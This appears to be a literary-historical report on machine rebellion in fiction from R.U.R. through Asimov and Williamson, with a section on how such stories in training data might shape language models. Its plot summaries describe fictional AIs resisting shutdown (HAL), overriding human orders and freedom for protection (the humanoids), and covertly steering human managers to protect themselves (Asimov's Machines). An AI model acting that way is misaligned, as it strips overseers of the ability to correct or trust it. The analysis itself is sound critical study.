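# Machine Rebellion in Science Fiction, Film and News from the 1920s to 2026

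## Four motives that stories give to machines

Machine rebellion is a recurring plot in science fiction in which artificial beings turn against the people who made them. Stories about artificial servants are much older than the genre. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four expert workshops from 2017 and 2018, traces the oldest known example to Homer's *Iliad*, where golden attendants with minds and voices serve the smith-god Hephaestus. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers rise against their human masters, introduced the word "robot". The word comes from the Czech *robota*, compulsory labour, and SF Encyclopedia's reference entry *Robots* treats that origin as a clear sign that Čapek was writing about slavery, class and race. In the century since, writers and film-makers have invented murderous computers,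 devoted butlers, abused androids and robot shipmates. In the 2020s these stories also became training data, because companies train chatbots on enormous collections of text.

In the introduction to *The Complete Robot* (1982), the American writer Isaac Asimov recalled that the robot stories he read as a teenager fell into two classes. He called the larger class Robot-as-Menace. In the smaller, Robot-as-Pathos, cruel humans mistreated lovable robots. Asimov wanted to write neither kind. According to a summary of his account on TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues plot devices, he wrote about robots as sensible tools and gave them built-in laws to keep out both menace and pathos. He conceded that two late stories in the same book still fell into these classes, one in each, even though the robots in both follow the laws.

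Later scholars used more categories. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted their findings into four pairs of a hope and its matching fear: immortality and inhumanity, ease and obsolescence, gratification and alienation, and dominance and uprising. Of these eight, only uprising is something a machine might want. University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* comes closer to the machine's side, describing a study in which fictional AI ranges from a simple tool to a supporter, a partner, and an agent with its own goals. But that last category could include machines that rebel, befriend people or keep to themselves.

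This report sorts machines by four motives: rebellion, servility, cooperation and tragedy. A rebellious machine acts against its makers or masters for ends of its own. A servile machine wants to obey and serve, or is designed to. A cooperative machine chooses to help people as a partner. A tragic machine is a victim, harmed or destroyed by the nature its makers gave it or by how people treat it. Because tragedy concerns what happens to a machine more than what it wants, a tragic machine can also be a rebel, a servant or a partner, and many are.

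### What in the plot decides the motive

Some fictional machines act on goals that nobody gave them. Such a machine is a rebel only if it also acts against the people who made or command it. In Harl Vincent's story "Rex" (1934), a robot rebels by seizing the world and preparing to remake humanity in the image of the robot. The virtual assistants in the film *Her* (2013) do not turn on their makers, but they form intimate relationships with many people, which nobody had foreseen. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) lists the film among hypothetical failures of AI, though it acknowledges that most of the people involved change for the better.

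Independence of this kind is hard to measure. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, assembled 115 fictional AIs with the help of Japanese critics and a writer. They planned to score each on traits such as friendliness, consciousness and independence from humans, but decided after discussion that independence did not suit a scale. Friendliness did, but a friendliness score cannot identify motive, because a devoted slave and a willing partner would both score high.

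A machine is a partner rather than a slave if it could have refused to help. Asimov's robots must obey human orders unless obedience would harm a human being, and *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) points to a line in his story "Runaround" about builders who put "healthy slave complexes" into early robots. Such a robot may be kind, but it does not choose to help. Cooperation is unstable because it requires a machine that could walk away. In a lecture summary for the University of Cambridge, Dihal argues that people's hopes for AI require machines with humanlike qualities, and that those qualities would also give the machines the autonomy to disappoint those hopes. If that is right, any machine capable of real partnership is also capable of revolt, and a story's author has to supply a reason why it stays. If the machine never has a chance to refuse, servility is the safer reading.

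Servile machines in fiction tend to be ones whose obedience has gone wrong, because perfect obedience gives a writer little to work with. Dihal remarked in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that Asimov's laws are a storytelling device, and that there would be no story if they worked perfectly. Machines whose obedience has gone wrong are easy to mistake for hostile ones.

Whether a story is a tragedy depends on whom the author wants the audience to pity. In Eando Binder's "The Robot Aliens" (1935), the machines come in peace and hostile humans abuse them, so readers are clearly meant to pity the machines. Pity also depends partly on casting. The Royal Society observes that viewers of the television series *Westworld* identify easily with its robots because they are watching human actors express human emotions. A machine that looked less human would probably get less sympathy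 for the same grievance.

Readers and audiences can also pity a machine that kills. Dihal argues in *Enslaved Minds*, which takes *R.U.R.* as an example, that human slaves were justified in rebelling and that people might think the same of intelligent machines. On that view, Čapek's robots are both rebels and victims.

### Hard cases

The false Maria in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) is a robot made to look like a workers' leader. It incites the workers to smash the machines that keep their homes from flooding. Its motive is servility, because it shows no will apart from that of the two men who set its goals, a ruler who wants the leader discredited and an inventor who wants revenge.

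In *Terminator 2* (1991), the rebel computer network Skynet sends a machine to kill a boy, and human fighters reprogram an older model to protect him. The two machines have different motives, so each needs its own label. Even then the labels are inexact, because the assassin is strictly the servant of a rebel, and the protector begins as a servant but moves towards partnership when it finally disobeys the boy's order.

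Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is harder to classify. Its robots, the humanoids, are directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they do this by forbidding every risk and operating on the brains of anyone who objects. McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, describes the novel that grew out of the story as a takeover by "benevolent robots". Rebellion requires ends of the machine's own, and the humanoids have only the end their inventor gave them, so servility fits better. The fit is imperfect because they overrule everybody, including their inventor. They are still servants if "obey" refers to the standing directive, but arguably not if it refers to the person giving orders today.

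In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer called Mike joins the Moon's prisoners in their fight for freedom. Mike works against the authorities it was supposed to serve, but this is better described as cooperation than rebellion, because Mike acts as the prisoners' friend and ally and has taken up their aim.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of its crew. Osawa and colleagues still group it with "buddy" machines, which typically help people at work, and note that such machines sometimes get out of control because their human orders create dilemmas. Viewers can defend reading HAL as a servant driven to kill by conflicting orders or as a rebel that kills to stay switched on. The film is also among the 15 that Molesworth et al. (2025), in *Metaphors of symbiosis*, examine for what they suggest about humans and AI working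 together. A machine that works alongside people can have any of the four motives.

### Motive and outcome

Judging a machine's motive by its number of victims gives the wrong answer for the false Maria, the humanoids and Rex. The false Maria and the humanoids do enormous damage without any hostility of their own. Rex is thoroughly hostile, but humans overthrow its regime before it can carry out its plan.

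*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* groups stories by outcome. It takes the *Terminator* films as the model of a common theme, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. The variations it lists include the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which imprisons humanity to end conflict, as well as the computer VIKI in the film *I, Robot* (2004) and Williamson's humanoids, to which it ascribes the same goal. The grouping is reasonable for an engineer who wants to prevent disasters, because people lose their freedom in every case, but it hides a difference that matters for the remedy. Stricter obedience might have restrained Skynet, but it would not help with the humanoids, who cause harm by following their directive to the letter.

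*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) records the reason for a decision separately from the harm. It covers 13,058 moments from 783 works and uses tags to explain why a machine decided badly. In one moment, Data, the android officer of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, introduces another character to negative emotions. The explanation given is a lack of empathy, with no suggestion of ill will. Data understands how emotions work but does not feel them as humans do, so he does not fully grasp the pain he might cause.

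### How the unit of counting changes the hostile share

Researchers usually measure how common hostile machines are by reporting a hostile share, the fraction of works or machine characters that they class as villains or threats. This share depends heavily on what they count. The ten films in this table are invented.

| Invented films | Hostile machines | Other machines | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|---|
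| 2 big war films | 2 | 1 | 60 million |
| 2 small thrillers | 2 | 0 | 10 million |
| 6 comedies and family films | 0 | 15 | 30 million |
| All 10 films | 4 | 16 | 100 million |

Four of the ten films have a machine villain, so the hostile share is 40 percent by film. Four of the 20 machine characters are hostile, or 20 percent, because the comedies have many harmless robots. Weighted by audience, the share is 70 percent, because most of the tickets were for the war films. A journalist could accurately report any of the three figures.

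Smaller decisions also change the percentages. Suppose the war films sold 30 million tickets each, and one of them has a friendly machine on the human side, as *Terminator 2* does. Classifying that film as mixed instead of hostile lowers the hostile share to 30 percent by film and 40 percent by audience. Suppose instead that a villain in one of the war films commands 100 identical robot soldiers. Counting each soldier as a character makes 104 of 120 machines hostile, or 87 percent.

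The same choices arise in published studies. Osawa and colleagues kept only the AI with the most unusual features from each work. That suits a survey of how varied fictional AI can be, but it would leave out one of the two opponents in *Terminator 2*. *SciFi-Benchmark* counts moments, so a long television series can weigh far more than a single film.

### Why the mix of stories could matter to a language model

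A language model is a program trained to predict text, and it is the core of chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers use a corpus, a very large body of text that includes web pages and books. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. Over a vast number of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and common plot patterns, such as what a robot in a story tends to do when its maker tries to switch it off. In post-training, developers train the model further, for instance on example conversations and ratings of its answers, to turn it into an assistant with a set character and rules. The mix of stories in the corpus could matter because the assistant is itself an AI. When it has to produce the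 words of an AI in an awkward situation, patterns learned from fictional AIs may make some continuations more likely, and post-training may or may not remove that tendency. The mix depends on the amount of text about each story, not the number of films or tickets sold. If the two invented war films accounted for nine-tenths of all the reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction about the ten films, the model would be trained on far more text about their killer machines than about the fifteen harmless robots in the comedies.

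## Artificial workers who revolt, 1920 to 1937

When Čapek wrote *R.U.R.*, writers had been imagining dangerous artificial beings for at least a century. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist gives life to a creature, abandons it and suffers its revenge. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, considers the play's debt to the novel substantial, because in both works a flawed relationship between maker and creature ends in bloodshed. As Endersby (2022) recounts in *Robots in Science Fiction*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a satirical letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He warned that machines were improving so fast that they would eventually succeed humans as the dominant form of life, with people tending them as "patient slaves", and he urged an immediate war against them. In Butler's novel *Erewhon*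 (1872), the people of an imaginary country have banned machinery for this reason. Butler's machines need no grievance to defeat humans, but Čapek's robots have one, as Shelley's creature does. Unlike the creature, which has no allies, they are factory-made workers who number in the millions. Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922) described Čapek's inventor as going into "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale".

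### From cheap labour to revolt

Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), in the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, opens in the office of an island factory. The general manager, Harry Domin, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, how the business began. A physiologist, old Rossum, discovered a substance that behaved like living matter and tried to build a complete human being to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted only a cheap worker, so he left out everything that did not help with work, such as happiness and the wish to play the piano. The factory now mixes paste for a thousand robots at a time, prepares livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves and veins in a mill. A robot costs $150, including clothes, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen, and the best grade lasts about twenty years.

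These robots want nothing. Domin tries to prove to Helena that his typist, Sulla, is a robot by ordering Sulla to the dissecting room, and Sulla does not object. Helena represents the Humanity League, which hopes to free the robots and pay them wages, but the managers reply that robots would have nothing to spend wages on. Occasionally a robot throws down its work and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and send the robot to a stamping mill to be destroyed, but Helena suspects that it is a sign of a soul. Dr Gall, the head of the experimental department, is developing pain nerves so that robots will stop damaging themselves in the machinery.

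Ten years later Helena is Domin's wife, and the outside world is collapsing even though the robots are still obedient. American workmen have smashed robots, other people have armed robots against those workmen, and governments have bought robot armies. A newspaper reports that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, and Helena thinks their commander ordered the killings. Human births have stopped.

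Helena has also persuaded Gall to make some robots more human, hoping they would understand people better and not hate them. Gall could not give them souls, but over three years he altered the bodies of a few hundred robots, mainly their "irritability". One of them, Radius, has a better brain than the rest, and Helena got him a job in the factory library so that he could read everything. Radius smashes statues, refuses to work and tells her, "I don't want a master. I want to be master over others." Standing orders require the factory to destroy him, but Helena saves him, and he later leads the attack on the island.

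A robot organisation founded at Le Havre orders robots everywhere to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and return to work. Robots already hold the world's weapons and outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The managers plan to trade Rossum's manuscript, which contains the secret of making robots, for their lives, but they learn that Helena burned it that morning, hoping to close the factory. The robots storm the house and kill everyone except Alquist, the head of the building department, who still lays bricks himself. Radius spares him because "He works with his hands like the Robots", and orders him to build for them.

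A year later the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and made more goods than they can store, but they cannot make more robots, and eight million of them have died. They beg Alquist, the man they spared, for the formula, but he never knew it. He has almost given up when he hears two of the humanised robots, Primus and a robot also named Helena, laughing together. He tests them by threatening to dissect one, and each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve.

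English-speaking audiences saw a milder play than Czech ones. Seton Hill University's *RUR* notes that Selver merged two robot characters and toned down the ending. In the fuller text, the robot leader, Damon, lies screaming on the dissecting table and orders Alquist to continue. In the 1923 version, Radius volunteers to be dissected, but Alquist cannot bring himself to begin.

### Why the robots rebel, and which ones do

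The characters disagree about the cause of the revolt. Gall blames his own alterations to the robots. Busman, the business manager, answers that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and blames the number of robots and the customers who kept ordering more. Alquist blames all the managers, himself included, for destroying mankind in pursuit of profit and progress. Radius later gives a reason drawn from his reading: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings."

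Gall and Busman could both be right. A few hundred altered robots might have led the revolt, and millions more might have followed because following orders was all they knew. In that case, most of the robots who kill are still obeying orders, but from new commanders. The cramp is a reason to doubt this explanation, because it afflicts robots before Gall has altered any of them. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012) suggests that the new pain nerves seemed to start the trouble, but Gall is still working on those nerves when the managers describe the cramp to Helena.

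Of the four motives, servility is clearest in Sulla and rebellion in Radius. The robots as a people are tragic because their makers gave them short lives and no way to have children. Jordan quotes a differently worded edition in which Radius complains that mankind gave them "too little life". Cooperation is the hardest motive to find. Radius offers his own body for Alquist's research, but only after threatening him, so the two are partners only in a loose sense. Primus and the robot Helena help each other freely, and by leaving together they give Alquist the future he has been praying for. But they don't do it for his sake, and Primus threatens to kill him. The play has all four motives only if cooperation includes a partnership between two robots, with a human as a grateful bystander.

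### Workers or slaves

Higbie, a labour historian, argues that the robot originally represented the industrial worker. The play appeared just after the Russian Revolution, during a worldwide wave of strikes. Employers were adopting assembly lines and scientific management, the American engineer Frederick Taylor's system of timing each worker's movements and setting a rigid pace. To Higbie, Domin's speeches about abundance echo Henry Ford. The robots organise internationally, issue a manifesto and spare the one man who does manual work. Domin responds by planning to build "National Robots" of different colours and languages, so that robots from different factories will hate each other and never unite. Early productions in New York and Chicago encouraged the comparison by dressing the robots in identical grey tops and black trousers and the managers in business suits.

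Endersby traces the employers' side of this story back to 1835, when the Scottish chemist Andrew Ure praised a self-acting spinning machine called the "Iron Man". Mill owners had installed it to stop strikes, and Ure hoped it would make workers docile. Rossum's customers buy robots for much the same reason, but the robots eventually refuse to work too.

The robots can be read as slaves, first because they are owned. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" robots as street sweepers, Domin corrects her and says that the council bought them. Jordan points out that the Czech *robota* comes from a Slavic root meaning "slave", and Domin admits that he wanted to make all mankind an aristocracy supported by "mechanical slaves". Endersby compares Radius in his library with human slaves, whose owners usually tried to stop them learning to read for fear of revolutionary ideas. If the comparison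 holds, Radius has the same justification for revolt that Dihal grants to human slaves. Some companies used the comparison with slaves as a selling point. Higbie describes a 1926 General Electric advertisement, headed "Slaves", that showed a dark-skinned man carrying a heavy load. It called electric motors America's slaves, and Higbie observes that it invited readers to think of themselves as slave owners.

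The slavery reading fits the robots' condition better, because they earn nothing, cannot leave, and are sent to the mill when they wear out. Their revolt, however, fits the labour reading better. The distinction matters because higher wages and shorter hours might settle a strike but would not satisfy someone who objects to having an owner. Neither reading excuses the extermination of mankind, and Radius's wish to rule people goes well beyond a wish to be free.

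### How audiences took sides

*R.U.R.* opened in New York in October 1922 and ran for more than 180 performances. Critics were lukewarm about it as drama but argued at length about the revolt, and Higbie finds that they divided along class lines. John Corbin of the *New York Times* wrote that the true enemy of civilisation was "the mechanized human being", stunted by industry and interested only in power. He connected the play with Lothrop Stoddard's *The Revolt Against Civilization* (1922), a bestseller that blamed revolutions on people it considered inferior. William Perlman, a reader in Brooklyn, saw the play as an attack on the philanthropy of employers who told workers not to think and then built them libraries, which at least fits what happens to Radius. Robert Allerton Parker, in the *Independent*, accepted the robots as a symbol of the proletariat but found their sterility unconvincing,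 since real workers multiplied, which alarmed him.

Labour writers tended to identify with the robots. Rosa Knuuti wrote in a magazine of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union, that the "people" the robots kill are the ruling class. The electrical workers' journal reported with some enthusiasm that the robots "rebelled, formed a union, took over the world". A writer in *Labor Age* recommended the play as a warning to capitalism but complained that Čapek had only a weak answer to how workers could rule once they had won. Victor Olander of the Illinois State Federation of Labor retold the plot in speeches to union conventions and compared Rossum's secret formula to the trade knowledge that employers kept from their workers. Union writers also enjoyed the love story, which reviewers elsewhere, on the left and right, found too sweet.

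The Spectator (1923) reported other interpretations from a public debate in London that June. The writer G. K. Chesterton treated the play as a story about capitalism. Another speaker, Commander Kenworthy, drew lessons from it about the madness of war and the need for internationalism, citing the managers' attempt to divide the robots.

In Michigan Public's *A play about the revolt of human workers* (2025), Higbie says that most audiences understood the robots as human workers who might overthrow their masters, as in Russia. His essay draws mainly on reviews, readers' letters and union journals, which are good evidence of what people with a political position wrote but weaker evidence of what other theatregoers thought.

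### What Čapek said he meant

Čapek took neither side. He told the London debaters that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University. In the same magazine, Jordan reports, he explained old Rossum as the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century and young Rossum as the modern scientist, who cares only about production. He called the result "the comedy of science", in which the product of the human brain has escaped human control. He took a darker view of the revolt in a letter, cited by Higbie, to the actress Olga Scheinpflugová, whom he later married. Writing about earlier drafts that ended with the robots' triumph, he said he had become afraid somebody might "lead the ignorant mass man against the world and God". That fear is closer to Corbin's fear of the crowd than to Knuuti's hopes for it.

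By the 1930s the word "robot", which came from Čapek's play, usually meant a metal machine, and Čapek objected. In a Czech newspaper column of June 1935, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he insisted that his robots came from chemistry and contained no cogwheels. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in them. He wrote that he had meant to protest against his contemporaries' superstitious faith in machines, and he conceded that he had lost. In his account, the robots can revolt because they are a new kind of living matter on the way to acquiring souls.

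Higbie traces the robot's change to a metal body through costumes. Robots wore riveted helmets in a 1929 New York production, and metal helmets and shoulder pads in a 1938 BBC television version. By then, newspapers were reporting on real mechanical men, and during the Depression people worried more about losing their jobs to machines than about work making them machine-like. Higbie argues that the metal body largely broke the link between robots and working-class revolt. Steel robots could still rebel in stories, but writers now had to give them another reason to do so.

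### *Metropolis*: the machine as an instrument

In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the workers who revolt are human. They run the machines beneath a city of the year 2026 while the managers live in skyscrapers. Higbie cites an early *New York Times* review that saw "an R.U.R. idea" and something of *Frankenstein* in the film, but Lang's robot, the false Maria, does not share the workers' grievance. The literary scholar Roslynn Haynes, in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, contrasts the robot with the real Maria, who tries to calm the workers and rescues their children from the coming disaster. The rebels burn the robot at the stake like a witch.

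Haynes interprets the false Maria as an uncontrollable woman who flouts the rules of society, but the robot flouts them only on instructions, whereas Radius chooses to go to war. Similarly, in the Italian film *The Mechanical Man* (1921), a criminal gang takes a remote-controlled robot from its inventor and uses it to commit crimes. In both films the harm depends on who gives the orders, so a better master would prevent it. There is no such assurance in *R.U.R.*, because Helena is the kindest person on the island and her kindness helps to produce Radius.

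### Robots in the early pulps

Robots also appeared in the pulps, cheap American fiction magazines such as *Amazing Stories* and *Astounding Stories*. SF Encyclopedia calls the early pulp robot stories "generally ambivalent". In David H. Keller's "The Psychophonic Nurse" (1928), a mechanical nurse looks after a child well enough but cannot replace a mother's love. The encyclopedia describes the nurse as cooperative, but its motive is servility, since it is a servant with no evident power to refuse. In Abner J. Gelula's "Automaton" (1931), the machine lusts after its creator's daughter, and the humans have to destroy it. This is a crude form of rebellion, in which the machine pursues its own desire against its maker's family. Harl Vincent wrote about a robot conqueror, Rex, in 1934, and Eando Binder wrote about ill-treated robot aliens in 1935.

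None of these machines has a worker's complaint about hours or ownership. Gelula's robot wants a woman, and Vincent's wants to remake mankind. In J. Storer Clouston's comic novel *Button Brains* (1933), people keep mistaking a robot for the man its maker modelled it on. The encyclopedia credits the book with introducing most of the malfunction jokes that later comedies used.

Historians disagree about how hostile the robots of this period were. Haynes writes that fictional robots are, with few exceptions, a threat to humanity. SF Encyclopedia describes portrayals that were mixed at first but soon became more sympathetic, and it finds little evidence in robot stories from around 1940 of the fear of machines that Asimov said he was writing against. Both judgements rest on selected examples. Haynes's book is about scientists in fiction, so it emphasizes inventors who lose control of what they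 make, while the encyclopedia covers many minor magazine stories in which robots do no serious harm, such as one about a disappointing robot nurse.

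## Robots built to obey, 1938 to 1959

In the late 1930s, American magazines began to print stories about lovable robots. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), two young men rebuild a household robot as a beautiful woman with emotions. She learns about love from romantic serials, falls for one of the men and marries him. When he dies many years later, she destroys herself with acid and leaves a note asking his friend to bury them together. Helen chooses her own husband, but her life with him is what two men of 1938 would have designed for her, so it is hard to tell partnership from servility. SF Encyclopedia describes the story as saccharine and lists several others from the next three years in which robots bear disappointment nobly or sacrifice themselves.

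The brothers Earl and Otto Binder, writing as Eando Binder, published "I, Robot" in January 1939. Its narrator is a robot, Adam Link, whose inventor realises that Adam can think when Adam drops a dog because it squeals. In Endersby's summary, the inventor dies in an accident, people assume that Adam killed him, and a mob hunts Adam. Hiding in the laboratory, Adam finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and understands what the mob fears. He could escape only by killing people, so he switches himself off. Readers liked Adam enough that the Binders revived him for nine more stories, in which he wins an acquittal and runs a consulting business.

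Endersby credits Adam Link with directly inspiring "Robbie", which Isaac Asimov wrote at nineteen and published in 1940 as "Strange Playfellow". Asimov reprinted it with changes in *I, Robot* (1950), which took its title from Binder's story. According to Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), the publisher reused the title against Asimov's wishes.

Robbie is a mute robot nursemaid who looks after a girl named Gloria. Gloria's mother objects that a machine has no soul and that "no one knows what it may be thinking". Her husband answers that Robbie was built to be a child's companion, so he cannot help being faithful and kind, which nobody can promise of a human nurse. She sends Robbie away and replaces him with a collie, but Gloria misses him badly. Her father arranges a factory tour, where Gloria sees Robbie at work and runs towards him into the path of a tractor.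 She survives because Robbie reaches her before any human can react.

Gloria's father says Robbie was built to be servile, but Robbie does not always act that way. When Gloria wrongly accuses him of peeking during hide-and-seek, he sulks and refuses three times to give her a ride. He gives in only when she threatens to stop telling him stories.

### The Frankenstein complex

Asimov later described his robot stories as a deliberate campaign against plots in which robots destroy their creators. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, quoted on a University of Michigan page, he recalled growing tired of this "dull hundred-times-told tale" as a reader in the 1930s, and he blamed the influence of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* An Aberystwyth University page on his essays gives his definition of the "Frankenstein complex" as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". He reasoned like an engineer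 that robots are artifacts, and that their designers would give them safeguards just as people put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and insulation on wires. In another essay he suggested that people fear being supplanted by machines more than being hurt by them.

SF Encyclopedia questions Asimov's account of this history, with good reason. He introduced the phrase "Frankenstein complex" only in 1947, in "Little Lost Robot". Earlier fiction did include robots that turned on humans, such as Harl Vincent's conquering Rex, but Helen O'Loy and Adam Link had broken with that plot before Asimov did.

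The complex is much easier to find among the characters in these stories. Gloria's neighbours keep their children away from her house in the evenings, New York bans robots from its streets after dark, and Adam Link faces a lynch mob. Frightened humans are a convenient source of conflict in a story whose robot harms nobody. Asimov soon drew conflict from the robots' safeguards as well.

### The Three Laws at work in "Runaround"

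Asimov worked out his safeguards in conversation with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, and insisted that Campbell was their co-creator. *Three Laws of Robotics* traces their gradual arrival in print. "Robbie", as first published, does not mention them, "Liar!" (1941) mentions the first, and "Runaround" (1942) has all three:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
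2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

In the story, each law works as a "potential", a push inside the robot's brain that can be stronger or weaker, so the ranking is not as absolute as it sounds. An unusually strong Third Law can balance an unusually weak order.

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) follows two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, at a mining station on Mercury. The equipment that shields them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan tells an advanced robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. He gives the order casually because the job is routine. Five hours later Speedy is running in circles around the pool, and when the men find him he is quoting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

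Powell works out that volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron at that temperature, and Speedy is mostly iron. His makers had also strengthened the Third Law in his model because it cost as much as a battleship. The danger pushes Speedy away harder the closer he gets, while the weak order pulls him forward, so he runs in a circle at the distance where the two balance.

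This table uses invented numbers to show why both causes are needed to trap him. The push away from danger is strongest at the pool and falls by 4 with each mile from it.

| Case | Push at the pool | Pull of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot, casual order | 6 | 8 | Reaches the pool |
| Speedy, firm order | 12 | 14 | Reaches the pool |
| Speedy, casual order | 12 | 8 | Circles 1 mile out |
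| Speedy, casual order, extra gas | 16 | 8 | Circles 2 miles out |

The last row shows how Donovan tried to fix the problem. The men throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, to drive Speedy away from the pool. He retreats, but returns to his old circle as the gas drifts off. Powell realises that adjusting either law only moves the point of balance, and that he needs the First Law, which overrides both. He walks into the sunlight until he is too far out to get back alone, and calls out to Speedy that he is dying. Speedy comes to his senses and carries him into the shade. The men then send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and he returns in about forty-two minutes.

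Like Speedy, the old robot that Powell has ridden out on responds, though it is not supposed to move without a rider. When it notices the danger, it walks towards him on its own and keeps coming when he orders it to stop. This is correct behaviour under the laws, which rank preventing harm above obedience and so allow a robot to overrule a man for his own good.

### Faults in the rules

Asimov was pleased that the laws were imperfect, writing that their sixty-one words had "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying him with new stories. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. In "Little Lost Robot", ordinary robots keep rushing to rescue workers from brief, harmless doses of radiation, so the company builds a few robots without the half of the First Law that forbids letting humans come to harm. An exasperated engineer tells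 one of these to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among dozens of identical-looking robots.

The University of Michigan page attributes all the evil in Asimov's robot stories to humans who misuse robots or pervert the laws. That fits "Little Lost Robot" fairly well but not "Runaround", where two sensible decisions, protecting an expensive machine and giving a routine order in a routine tone, together nearly kill two men. The robots in these stories remain servile, and the suspense comes from working out exactly what they are obeying.

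### "With Folded Hands": protection without limit

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding* in July 1947, four months after "Little Lost Robot". At the start of the story, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, Mr Underhill sells clumsy mechanical servants in the town of Two Rivers. He discovers a new shop selling sleek humanoids and realises his business is in trouble. Meanwhile, his wife has taken in a sick old lodger, Mr Sledge.

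The humanoids soon run Underhill's house. They cook, clean and drive, and then they stop people from doing these things because stoves, tools and cars can injure them. They install doors that only they can open. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. The humanoids offer unhappy people drugs or brain surgery.

Sledge turns out to be their inventor. He built them on another planet after a terrible war, to save people from themselves, and protected their central brain against tampering so that no tyrant could misuse it. That protection now prevents him from altering it too. He tries to destroy the brain from a distance but fails, and the humanoids operate on him. He wakes up cheerful and convinced that his invention was a delusion. Underhill hastily assures the humanoids that he is happy too, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing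 left for him to do. Galaxy Press connects the gesture with a Roman sign of surrender.

Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, argues that Williamson was looking at Asimov's benevolent robot from a different angle rather than returning to the hostile robot. The wording of the laws supports this reading. The First Law, which ranks above obedience, forbids a robot to let a person come to harm but does not specify how likely or serious the harm must be. A robot that counted every risk as harm would have to refuse any order that left a person exposed to risk, and most everyday activities involve some risk. The old robot on Mercury carried Powell into the sunlight without protest and ignored his order only a few minutes later, when he was close to death. Asimov's robots are tolerable because they apply a sensible threshold that their laws never state, while Williamson's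 humanoids have none.

Sledge failed to settle what should happen when obedience and protection conflict, and he left himself no way to correct the mistake. An admirer of Asimov could reasonably object that he just wrote a bad rule and that a better one would protect freedom as well as safety, but his directive already included obedience.

Williamson gave McCaffery two explanations for the story. He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made him think that well-intentioned inventions might end in disaster, and in his notes he stated the theme that a perfect machine would be "perfectly destructive". Much later, he also traced the story to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch. His mother, afraid of scorpions and mountain lions, kept him in a crib for too long, and he could not hate the people who confined him because he loved them. The second explanation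 is a reconstruction by a man who had been through psychoanalysis, but it suits a story in which the captors mean well.

### "The Evitable Conflict": control without force

Asimov's own story about benevolent control, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), ends *I, Robot*. Four giant computers, the Machines, plan the economy of the whole Earth, and war, famine and unemployment are over. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about small errors. A steel company has produced too much, and a canal is two months late. Experts assure him that the Machines cannot make mistakes and would reject false data. He notices that the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their advice. He wants to outlaw the Society.

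Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, tells him he has it backwards. When a manager disobeys a Machine, the Machine adds the disobedience to its data and can slant its next answer so that the manager's deviation produces the result it intended. The errors must therefore be deliberate. The Machines serve humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity. Because losing the Machines would harm humanity badly, the First Law now also covers self-protection, which is otherwise the lowest of the three laws. The Machines therefore protect themselves first, by easing their opponents out of important jobs as gently as they can.

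Calvin admits that this is a guess, based on a lifetime with robots, and nobody in the story can check it. Each Machine was developed over ten rounds, with one artificial brain helping to design the next, and no human can follow the result. When Byerley asked a Machine about the steel, it replied only that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin thinks it was being kind, since the truth might make people unhappy. But a broken Machine might have given the same answer, and her theory could explain away almost any failure.

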